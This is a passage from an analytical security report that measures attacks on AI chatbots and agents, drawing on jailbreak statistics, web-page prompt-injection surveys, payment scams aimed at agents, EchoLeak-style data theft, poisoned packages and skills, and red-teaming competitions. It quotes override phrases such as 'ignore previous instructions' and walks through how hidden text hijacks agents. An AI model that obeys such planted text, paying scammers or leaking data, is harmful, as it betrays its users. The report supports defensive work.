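Sarig's other figures need similar care. According to the announcement, 20 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded, and attackers needed an average of 42 seconds and five interactions. That is about eight seconds per message, which a person pasting in prepared text could manage, though Sarig calls it "machine speed". Sarig also says that 90 percent of successful attacks leaked sensitive data. According to a catalogue entry for Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, this happened mainly through "prompt leaking", in which a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions. Many such leaks would do much less harm than the theft of customers' records. Pillar sells protection for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers.

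The GOV.UK team says its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts. At Pillar's success rate, about 100 would have worked. The government's defences may have been better than average, but the two organizations may also have defined success differently.

### Chatbots that can act

DPD's customer, Bakke and the British shopper all got chatbots to say what they wanted but gained little, because those chatbots could only talk. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested how easily customers can get this kind of verbal agreement. Its 100 attack messages covered ten types of customer service, and in each message a customer tried to get a refund or another unearned benefit. Five models replied to the messages, and two of them also judged whether each first reply went along with the attack.

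The attacks succeeded about 56 percent of the time in airline support and 28 percent at a hotel front desk, but only 2 to 6 percent of the time in housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. Each type of business was tested with only about ten messages, so the airline result may partly reflect Zhang's choice of messages. After adjustment for such differences, the success rate was 26.5 percent against DeepSeek v3.2 and 6.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.1. It was higher against GPT-5 (22.5 percent) than against the older GPT-4o (8.5 percent), so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to trick. None of the models had any tools, so a successful attack in this test produced only a promise, and whether the business loses anything depends on the systems behind the chatbot.

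Meta gave its Instagram support assistant much more power, including the ability to have password-reset links sent to users who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers asked it to send the links for other people's accounts to the attackers' own email addresses, and it did. The abuse began around April 17, 2026, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, and Meta discovered it on May 31. By then instructions were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account and took over short account names that they claimed could be resold for more than $500,000. The method reportedly failed on accounts that required a second login step, such as a code sent by text message.

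Meta notified at least 20,225 people, but the number of real victims may be lower. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count of 37 for that state an upper bound, because some of the people who logged in may have been the accounts' owners. Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen, but they could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth. Nobody has published an estimate of the total financial loss.

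It isn't clear that anyone needed to trick the model. A threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compares the incident to the way criminals talk human support staff into giving them access. But Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If Meta is right, training the model to resist persuasion would have helped little, because the assistant was meant to handle password reset requests.

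A count of jailbreaks would probably have missed the Instagram attacks altogether. The requests needed no forbidden topic and no familiar jailbreak text, and each one could look like an ordinary plea from a locked-out user. Operators of chatbots that can act should therefore watch for unusual actions as well as suspicious prompts. A sudden rise in resets sent to unfamiliar addresses, for example, might have alerted Meta weeks earlier. The most useful protection is a check that the chatbot can't override, such as a rule that reset links go only to an address already on file, or that an employee approves every large refund. (A support agent that reads emails or web pages also needs protection against indirect prompt injection.)

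A successful jailbreak of GOV.UK Chat may soon be able to do more harm. In the pilots, the chatbot drew only on published guidance and had no access to users' personal information, so a jailbreak could have produced little worse than an offensive or misleading answer. Government Digital Service is now experimenting with AI that acts on users' behalf. None of the 508 recorded attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat succeeded, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6 percent. If the rate of attempts stayed the same, a million questions would bring about 19,000 attempts, of which as many as 110 might succeed. Those successes could leave up to 110 people without their money if the chatbot were able to change where benefit payments go, whereas a chatbot that can only talk would give bad answers, mostly seen by the people who had asked for them.

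## Agents that read web pages written by attackers

An attacker can trick an agent that browses the web just by publishing a page and waiting for the agent to read it, without having to talk to it as they would to a shop's chatbot. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a blog that advertises a "limited" running shoe for $45. The blog's author also hid a message for AI agents far outside the visible part of the page. The message looks like an urgent system override, with an order to buy the shoe by credit card immediately.

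Suppose a user asks an agent to find good running shoes, and the agent comes across this blog. The message could lead to a purchase in five steps:

1. The agent requests the page. The blog's server sends back the page's code, plus *headers*, which are short notes to the visiting software that browsers don't display.
2. The agent's software converts the code into a form that the model can read. Some programs delete the formatting and keep only the words. The formatting was what kept the message out of sight, so the message now looks like any other paragraph.
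3. The software puts this text into the model's input, together with the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model writes its next step, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool. If it mistakes the message for an instruction, it may request the purchase.
5. The software carries out the request with the user's permissions, which may include a saved credit card.

The attacker needs no access to the application and doesn't even have to know which agent will visit.

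Exposure is harder to define for these agents than for a chatbot, because one malicious page can attack many deployments, but only those whose agents read it. An agent's exposure therefore depends on how many such pages exist and how often the agent comes across them. Researchers have mostly measured the number of pages.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) gives the most detailed count. Khodayari and Acharya searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search found 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, because people who write articles and tutorials about prompt injection use the same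 phrases. A partly manual review left 12,075 real injections, on 9,676 pages and only 285 hosts.

That is about one page in 124,000. The true rate is probably higher, because a search for English phrases misses other languages and unusual wording.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan for more examples, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Because these searches specifically targeted injections, the larger sample is useful for studying what injections are like, but not for estimating how common they are.

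Most of the injections are copies of a small number of templates. There are 363 templates in total, and 54 of them account for 95 percent of all cases. The most common, which asks the model to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. A template that asks for a story appears 1,463 times but on only two hosts, while one that asks the model to repeat a fixed phrase forever appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. Ranking the templates by hosts instead of injections would therefore give a quite different order. The 1,018 hosts are half of all the hosts in the study, and a single piece of software or one hosting company may have added the injection to all of them.

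Most of these injections (78 percent) came from the websites' own operators. Another 20 percent were in material that people had posted on platforms, such as job advertisements. Only 1.4 percent were in visitors' comments, although security researchers often worry about outsiders who plant text on someone else's website.

More than 87 percent of the injections are invisible to human visitors. About half are in headers, which an agent never sees if its software passes on only the page's text. Injections also tend to persist. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of the page from a year earlier, 66 percent of those copies already contained an injection. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, although job boards and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular sites. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites probably encounters fewer injections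 than the overall rate suggests.

### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and Acharya used the wording of each injection to classify its aim and the kind of agent it seemed to target. They distinguished scrapers that collect pages in bulk, AI search tools, customer-support agents, hiring tools that screen applicants, and "task agents" that do jobs such as filling in forms.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Agents targeted |
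|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Scrapers, search tools, support agents, task agents |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Scrapers, search tools |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Scrapers, search tools, task agents |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | All five kinds |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 | Search tools, support agents, hiring tools |
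| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Support agents, task agents |

(One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.)

Scrapers are the main target of these injections. Many website owners don't want AI companies to collect their pages, so they use injections to keep scrapers away or to spoil the collected data. Nearly all of the disruptive injections are instructions to output garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition.

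The researchers class disruption as offensive, and protection and detection as defensive, but the two sides overlap heavily. The writer of one notice in their collection asks the model to return random numbers, then declares that any company training on the page gives up its intellectual property, presumably to stop the training. The host counts in the table imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts have both disruptive and protective labels, and on most of those hosts a single injection has both. Much of the largest "offensive" category therefore probably comes from people defending their own pages.

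Some injections are meant to detect AI visitors. A job advertisement may ask any AI that writes an application to include an odd phrase, so the employer can spot applications written by agents. Security researchers also write defensive instructions. Unit 42's article on these attacks opens by asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes.

The promotional injections are more self-serving. Most are instructions for search tools to recommend a product or cite a page as the authoritative source. Forty-eight were meant to promote a job candidate. One of these was an instruction for the hiring tool to give the candidate ten out of ten in every category and take five points off everyone else.

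Only 13 injections, about one in 1,200, were designed to extract data. Nine targeted the model's hidden instructions and four targeted secrets such as keys. Another 157, on 24 hosts, contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Khodayari and Acharya identify customer-support agents as the main target of both kinds of injection, and warn that even rare attacks on these agents could matter because they may have access to customers' records and internal systems. However, a support agent that reads only its own company's documents and its customers' messages would never encounter these web pages.

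Injections that openly try to destroy or steal something make up about 1 percent of the total. A safety team that allocated effort by number of injections would devote most of it to protecting scrapers from injections that involve random numbers. The companies that run scrapers may want that protection, but some website owners would object. Khodayari and Acharya don't take a side, but they argue that the web needs a better standard for owners to state which automated uses they allow.

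### How often models obey

An injection does nothing unless a model follows it. To test this, Khodayari and Acharya picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms:

- **plain text**, with all formatting removed
- **HTML**, the page's code
- **the raw response**, which includes the headers
- **a snapshot** of the page as a browser displays it, with its structure preserved

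This made 5,200 trials. The researchers read every response and counted an injection as successful if the model followed it instead of writing the summary.

The models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. They obeyed 3.9 percent of the time on plain text, 1.1 percent on HTML and on snapshots, and 0.2 percent on raw responses. The highest rate was 8 percent, for small models (up to 8 billion parameters) on plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups of models on the same text.

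The researchers argue that a page's structure helps a model recognize an injection. HTML may show that a sentence is in a comment or in text too small to read, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. But the low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading, because many pages in those forms were too long for some models, and between a fifth and a quarter of the trials ended in an error. The snapshots are better evidence because only 3.5 percent of those trials failed, and the models still obeyed injections far less often than they did on plain text.

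Developers can therefore reduce the risk by changing how their software prepares pages, without retraining a model. They could also remove text that a human visitor wouldn't see. That would catch most of the injections in this study but would probably work less well on the pages in Unit 42's data, where 37.8 percent of injections were visible text.

Noticing an attack isn't enough to stop a model from following it. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German as instructed. The two commercial models without public parameters, one of which was GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for small models.

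Together, these results give a rough estimate of the danger from ordinary browsing. If an agent read random pages from the archive as plain text, about one page in 124,000 would contain an injection, and the model would follow about one in 26 of those. The agent would therefore be redirected about once every three million pages, usually to produce nonsense.

This estimate has two serious weaknesses. The models in the test had no tools and only one task, so they may have behaved differently from an agent in the middle of a long job. Agents also find pages through search results, which attackers can manipulate, rather than at random.

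Live tests on real agents would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), a personal website served its visitors one of three invisible instructions to contact a logging address and give the visiting agent's name. The test ran for eleven days in April. The log recorded 59 requests, of which 11 were tests of the set-up, so at most 48 came from agents that obeyed. Some of those 48 may have come from ordinary crawlers, which often follow any address they find in a page's code, so the experiment required a name for full confirmation. One injection in Khodayari and Acharya's collection uses a stricter check that requires the model's name and the sum of two numbers, which a simple crawler couldn't work out.

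### Why other scans look more alarming

In April 2026 Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, had Gemini judge the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. Some instructions were helpful, such as requests to add useful context to a summary. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude. The researchers mostly saw individual website owners experimenting or playing pranks, and they saw few of the advanced methods that academics had published.

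Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Repeating the same search on successive editions of the archive is a sensible way to measure a trend, but Google gives no absolute numbers. An increase from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32 percent, so the figure is weak evidence of a growing threat unless the starting number was large.

Unit 42's account is much more alarming, describing these attacks as "no longer merely theoretical" and "actively weaponized". The most common intent in its data was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by data destruction (14.2 percent) and getting harmful content past AI moderators (9.5 percent), such as a scam advertisement aimed at an AI reviewer. In Khodayari and Acharya's data, by contrast, destructive commands make up only 1 percent of injections and appear on about 1 percent of hosts.

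The difference may come largely from how each team found its pages. Common Crawl collects ordinary websites. Unit 42 used telemetry from its company's own security systems and describes the sites behind the attacks as malicious. A security company has good reason to look for dangerous pages and ignore a blogger's notice to scrapers. Suppose that 1,000 pages contain injections and ten of them, or 1 percent, have destructive commands. If a company's systems pick up only 70 of those pages, including all ten destructive ones, the share in its sample is 14 percent. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases behind its percentages, so readers can't tell how selective its sample was.

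Common Crawl could also miss some of the worst pages. It skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers. Some of the pages that Unit 42 found assemble their instructions only after a browser opens them, so a copy of the original code wouldn't contain the finished text. An attacker could also show an injection to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else, and neither of the Common Crawl searches would be likely to find the injection.

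Another reason for the difference is that Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if it worked. One of its "critical" cases is a page with commands to delete a computer's files and crash it, though Unit 42 thinks the page's author was trying to stop AI tools from collecting data. Google found a similar file-deletion command and considered it unlikely to succeed. The two companies may be seeing much the same behaviour and reporting it differently because Google considers how likely an injection is to work.

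In April, the security company Forcepoint published a third set of examples, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which classes all ten as attacks. Two seek payments and one tries to delete files, but several others look like jokes or attempts to keep AI readers away. One asks for a poem about corn. Another tries to make a model refuse to continue and has the label "AI funnies" in the page's code. A third asks for a secret key but also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be a puzzle.

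Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani argues that finding the same templates on several sites suggests organized tools. But the templates could also spread because people copy jokes and notices from each other. Khodayari and Acharya found heavy copying among injections that were mostly not attempts at theft or sabotage.

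The collections also overlap, so someone who read all four reports could easily count the same page more than once. A page that tries to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Sewani's list and Unit 42's. Unit 42 quotes an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and so do Khodayari and Acharya.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Four of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describes in detail involve payments. Besides the running shoes and the $5,000 transfer, one page tries to sign the user up for a paid plan and another asks for a donation. Most of these are blunt demands that a sensible agent should find suspicious.

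Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from mid-2026, describes a more careful scam. The scammer built fake documentation for programming software and filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches. An agent looking for help with the software would read that a missing licence had caused an error and that a $3 key would fix it. The same claim appeared in invisible text and in the page's *metadata*, the structured description that search engines use. The visible page also asked human programmers to pay.

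The creator's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had ten projects that linked to similar websites, including the running-shoe blog that Unit 42 had reported in March. The same person or group therefore probably made both sites, and had switched from giving agents blunt orders to giving them a plausible reason to pay.

Zscaler's researchers built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models, using no real money. Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. None of these is a small model like those that did worst in Khodayari and Acharya's test.

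Four models out of 26 is about 15 percent, but this isn't directly comparable with the 1.6 percent of trials in which models obeyed an ordinary injection, because one figure counts models and the other counts trials. There is still good reason to expect the payment scam to work better. A typical injection is an instruction to abandon the task, whereas the scam makes the payment look like a step towards finishing it. A model could reject every instruction to ignore its user and still pay $3 because the key seemed necessary for the user's task.

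The second scam that Zscaler tested was a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Invisible text described the copy as the official site. When the researchers also gave the models the real DeBank site, none accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An agent that handles money could therefore benefit from a list of trusted addresses, just as people are safer using a bookmark for their bank than searching for it.

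It isn't clear that any agent outside a test has paid. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, mentions financial losses. But the OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's own report doesn't identify a victim. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than the fake key's price, and Zscaler suggests the owner may have used the wallet in earlier attacks.

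The lack of confirmed losses is somewhat reassuring, but the expected loss could rise quickly as people give agents more authority. The PayPal page would at worst make a summarizing tool produce a strange summary, but an agent that can make payments without approval could lose its user $5,000. A spending limit would cap the loss even if the model followed every instruction on the page.

Allocating safety effort by model capability could miss this risk, because a weaker model with a credit card can lose more money than a stronger one without one. Google expects more attacks, partly because more capable agents are more valuable targets.

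### Messages and posts that crawlers can't see

All of these counts come from web pages that anyone can collect. Common Crawl leaves out most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X, and Google's researchers have seen injections on social media but kept them for a separate study. Posts and comments are the easiest way for a stranger to put text on a popular site, so leaving out social media could make the 1.4 percent share for visitors' comments much too low for the internet as a whole.

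Attacks through email are even harder to measure from outside, because researchers can't scan other people's inboxes. Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an email attack may work without any input from the user. Gavish doesn't expect to "solve" the problem and move on. There doesn't seem to be a comparable public count of injections in email, and an email provider can infer very little about its own exposure from the number of malicious web pages, because attackers can email a chosen victim instead of waiting for a useful victim's agent to find their page.

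## Agents with tools, credentials and third-party add-ons

When hidden text misleads an agent such as an email assistant, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to read and change, and where it is allowed to send data.

Suppose a lawyer's AI assistant opens an email from a stranger that tells it to collect the firm's client files and send them to an outside address. The theft works only if the same agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. If the assistant can read only a nearly empty inbox, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can read the files but can't send anything out, the lawyer may get a strange summary, but the files don't reach the stranger. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, even if the model follows the malicious instruction every time.

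Some of the ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. Email is obvious, but loading an image from a website also sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can contain stolen text.

Even without an outward channel, an agent that can delete files, approve a colleague's code or make payments can do other kinds of harm, and a stranger's instruction may be enough to cause it. An attacker can also target many agents with one email, as with a malicious web page, since Anthropic points out that the same text can go to a thousand inboxes.

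### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how the attack, called EchoLeak, combined untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send data out. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it, and looked up private data elsewhere in the company's files. It then put the data into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. No employee had to click on anything.

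The subtitle of the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack targeted a real product, but the theft was a controlled demonstration. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers.

Microsoft still gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Such scores measure how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how bad the result would be, but not how often anyone tries. EchoLeak would therefore rank near the top of a list ordered by severity but at the bottom of one ordered by recorded attacks.

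The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because this kind of theft can leave few traces. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration from 2025, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's web address. The request came from the research service rather than the user's computer, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed that flaw too, and nobody has reported victims.

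Criminals, not just researchers, may soon use indirect prompt injection against agents. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing tools to do so.

### LiteLLM: a poisoned package

Developers build most software from packages that other people publish, so an attacker who tampers with one package can reach everyone who installs it. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of the gateway LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The security firm Integrity360 says the criminal group TeamPCP did this with a stolen publishing credential. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner the project used on its own code.

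According to the security company Trend Micro, the poisoned versions stole cloud credentials, server login keys, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. This was a crime rather than a demonstration, and the attackers did not need to write a prompt or mislead a model.

It isn't clear how long people could download the packages. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health services, says that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after that start time. In Integrity360's timeline, researchers discovered the attack at 11:48, when a bug in the malware crashed their system. If that is right, 40 minutes is probably too short, because PyPI would have removed the packages at about 11:19, before anyone discovered the problem.

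A longer window would probably mean more victims, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of them or their losses. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were protected by default, because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs and so didn't pick up the poisoned ones. Without the bug in the malware, the theft could have continued for much longer.

### OpenClaw: malicious skills

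People can extend OpenClaw, an AI agent, with *skills*, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes code. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, which Koi Security disclosed on February 1, 2026, criminals published malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, then inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills installed malware that stole keys to language models, saved passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

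An installed skill is dangerous because it is not isolated from the agent. It can use the agent's files and command line, and Unit 42 explains that it can also act through accounts where the agent is already logged in.

Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in the marketplace, or 12 percent. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that a later Bitdefender scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8 percent. The total later reached 1,184, which investigators attributed to only twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

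*MalSkillBench* (2026) analyzed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 percent claimed the user or agent must first install another program. Ordinary antivirus software has a chance of catching that program. The analysis concludes that most of these skills were familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting and came from a few large campaigns. *ASTELD* argues that ordinary code scanners are "fundamentally insufficient" against malicious skills, because a harmful skill can consist entirely of plain-language instructions. This is a real problem for some skills, such as two described in *MalSkillBench* that rewrote the agent's account of its identity and purpose.

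None of these figures counts victims. Download counts can't fill the gap, because the attackers inflated them.

### Vercel: access that an AI tool kept

Some AI tools keep access to a user's accounts between tasks. When someone connects such a tool to Google Workspace, the tool receives a *token* that lets it into the account without a password. The token works until it expires or someone cancels it, so a thief who steals it may be able to enter the account even while the user and the model are idle.

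Attackers used this route in 2026 to reach Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. A Vercel employee used a tool made by a small AI company, Context.ai. Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February. The attackers obtained the tokens that Context.ai held, took over the employee's Google Workspace account, and then got into some of Vercel's internal systems. Vercel's bulletin, quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, says the attackers gained access to environment variables that were not marked as sensitive. These are settings that often contain passwords and keys.

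This was also a crime with real victims, but Vercel hasn't said how many. Trend Micro describes them as a limited subset of customer projects. Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts and some breaches that seemed unrelated, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*. Vercel suggested the problem at Context.ai could have affected hundreds of users at many other organizations. No figure for the financial loss seems to be public.

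Tokens that expire quickly, connections that give a tool only the access it needs, and a delay before installing new package versions would have helped LiteLLM's users and Vercel, whereas training models to resist prompt injection would not. EchoLeak is the case that most clearly depended on misleading a model, and it is also the only one of the four that was a demonstration rather than a crime. Four cases can't establish how common each attack route is, but they are a reason to spend some of the agent-security budget on protections outside the model.

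### What the red-teaming competitions measured

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often it would. Public *red-teaming* competitions, in which people have permission to attack AI systems to expose their weaknesses, provide better evidence of success rates.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4 percent. The security company Gray Swan reported success rates between 1.47 and 6.49 percent, depending on the model. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they mix direct attacks by users with indirect ones.

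*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that tested only indirect prompt injection, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was working for a user, and wrote text for a marked place in an email, file or web page that the agent would read next. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker used a marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it.

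Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of attempts. The rate was 4.8 percent for agents that used tools such as email, 3.1 percent for agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5 percent for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5 percent. At least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

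Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn, because participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. But an attacker can reuse a message that works. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Suppose an attacker needs 200 tries to find an email that misleads an assistant, a success rate of 0.5 percent. If the attacker makes those tries on a private copy and then sends the email that worked to 1,000 similar assistants, it might mislead 500 of them rather than the five that a 0.5 percent rate would predict. The actual number would probably be lower because real assistants differ in their tools and conversations. For the expected-loss formula, the success rate of finished attacks matters more than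 that of drafts.

Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical messages, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A company that uses a weaker model could therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed against a stronger one.

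### The latest results

Gray Swan now turns the best competition attacks into a standard test. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for 1,804 of these attacks. An attacker with one attempt had a 0.1 percent chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1, rising to 1.0 percent with 15 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models, at 9.2 percent with 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan ran the test but may not have tested every company's models with the same surrounding safeguards.

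A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers invent new ones. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade on the same 40 scenarios it would later attack. This is a much harsher test than most agents will face. The browser test reused attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

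| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 56.9% | 86.9% | 90.9% | 19.5% |
| Coding, with injection safeguards | 12.8% | 34.1% | 18.2% | 15.8% |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Browsing | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Browsing, with injection safeguards | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The safeguards in the coding test are *probes*, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The browsing safeguards add a second filter that can block a dangerous action just before the agent takes it. Against the strong coding attacker, the probes reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 by four-fifths, but nearly one attempt in five still succeeded.

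Fable 5.1's coding result has a strange cause. Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests send some of the model's work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this test the older model handled about 64 percent of the requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter didn't choose requests at random, so Fable 5.1 may have received the easier ones. Still, a safeguard against misuse of a dangerous capability seems to have made the product easier to hijack. (The same handover made no noticeable difference on Gray Swan's standard test.)

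Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so these figures describe the previous version.

Comparing developers is harder than comparing one developer's models, because developers don't all publish the same tests. VentureBeat looked at the safety documents for models current in spring 2026. Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent. OpenAI had published a single score, based on known attacks, for agents connected to outside services, and Google had published nothing on injection for Gemini 3.

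### Do more capable models resist injection better?

A more capable model should be better at noticing that an instruction in a marketing email didn't come from its user. But it may also be better at following instructions in general, including an attacker's, and at completing a complicated theft that a weaker model would fail to carry out.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, had slightly lower attack success rates. The correlation was −0.31, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. The researchers think a model's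 family and training matter more than its raw capability. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also notes that more capable models weren't consistently more robust.

Capability seemed to help more within the Claude family in that competition. The rate was 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent for the smallest, Haiku 4.5. The 2026 models do not fit that pattern. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the coding and browser tests but worse when operating a computer screen.

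In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, its more capable recent models were slightly more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models tested, 3.32 percent against Terra, and 2.94 percent against Luna, the least capable, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

*INFUSE* (2026), a test published in October, found a wider gap. Attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent. GPT-5-Nano's low rate may partly reflect limited ability, since an agent that can't complete the attacker's task will look robust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an even lower rate of 3.2 percent, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

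The best evidence that capability helps comes from a test of sales tactics rather than planted commands. *CAVEAT* (2026) put shopping agents in a store designed to steer them towards worse purchases. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, while GPT-5.6 Sol made it 51.7 percent of the time. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made it 90 percent of the time. Sales tactics and planted commands are different kinds of manipulation, but they overlap in scams like the fake $3 licence key.

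More reasoning doesn't reliably protect against injection itself. Against the strong coding attacker, extended reasoning cut Sonnet 5's failure rate from 40.3 to 19.5 percent, but Opus 5's rose from 84.9 to 90.9 percent.

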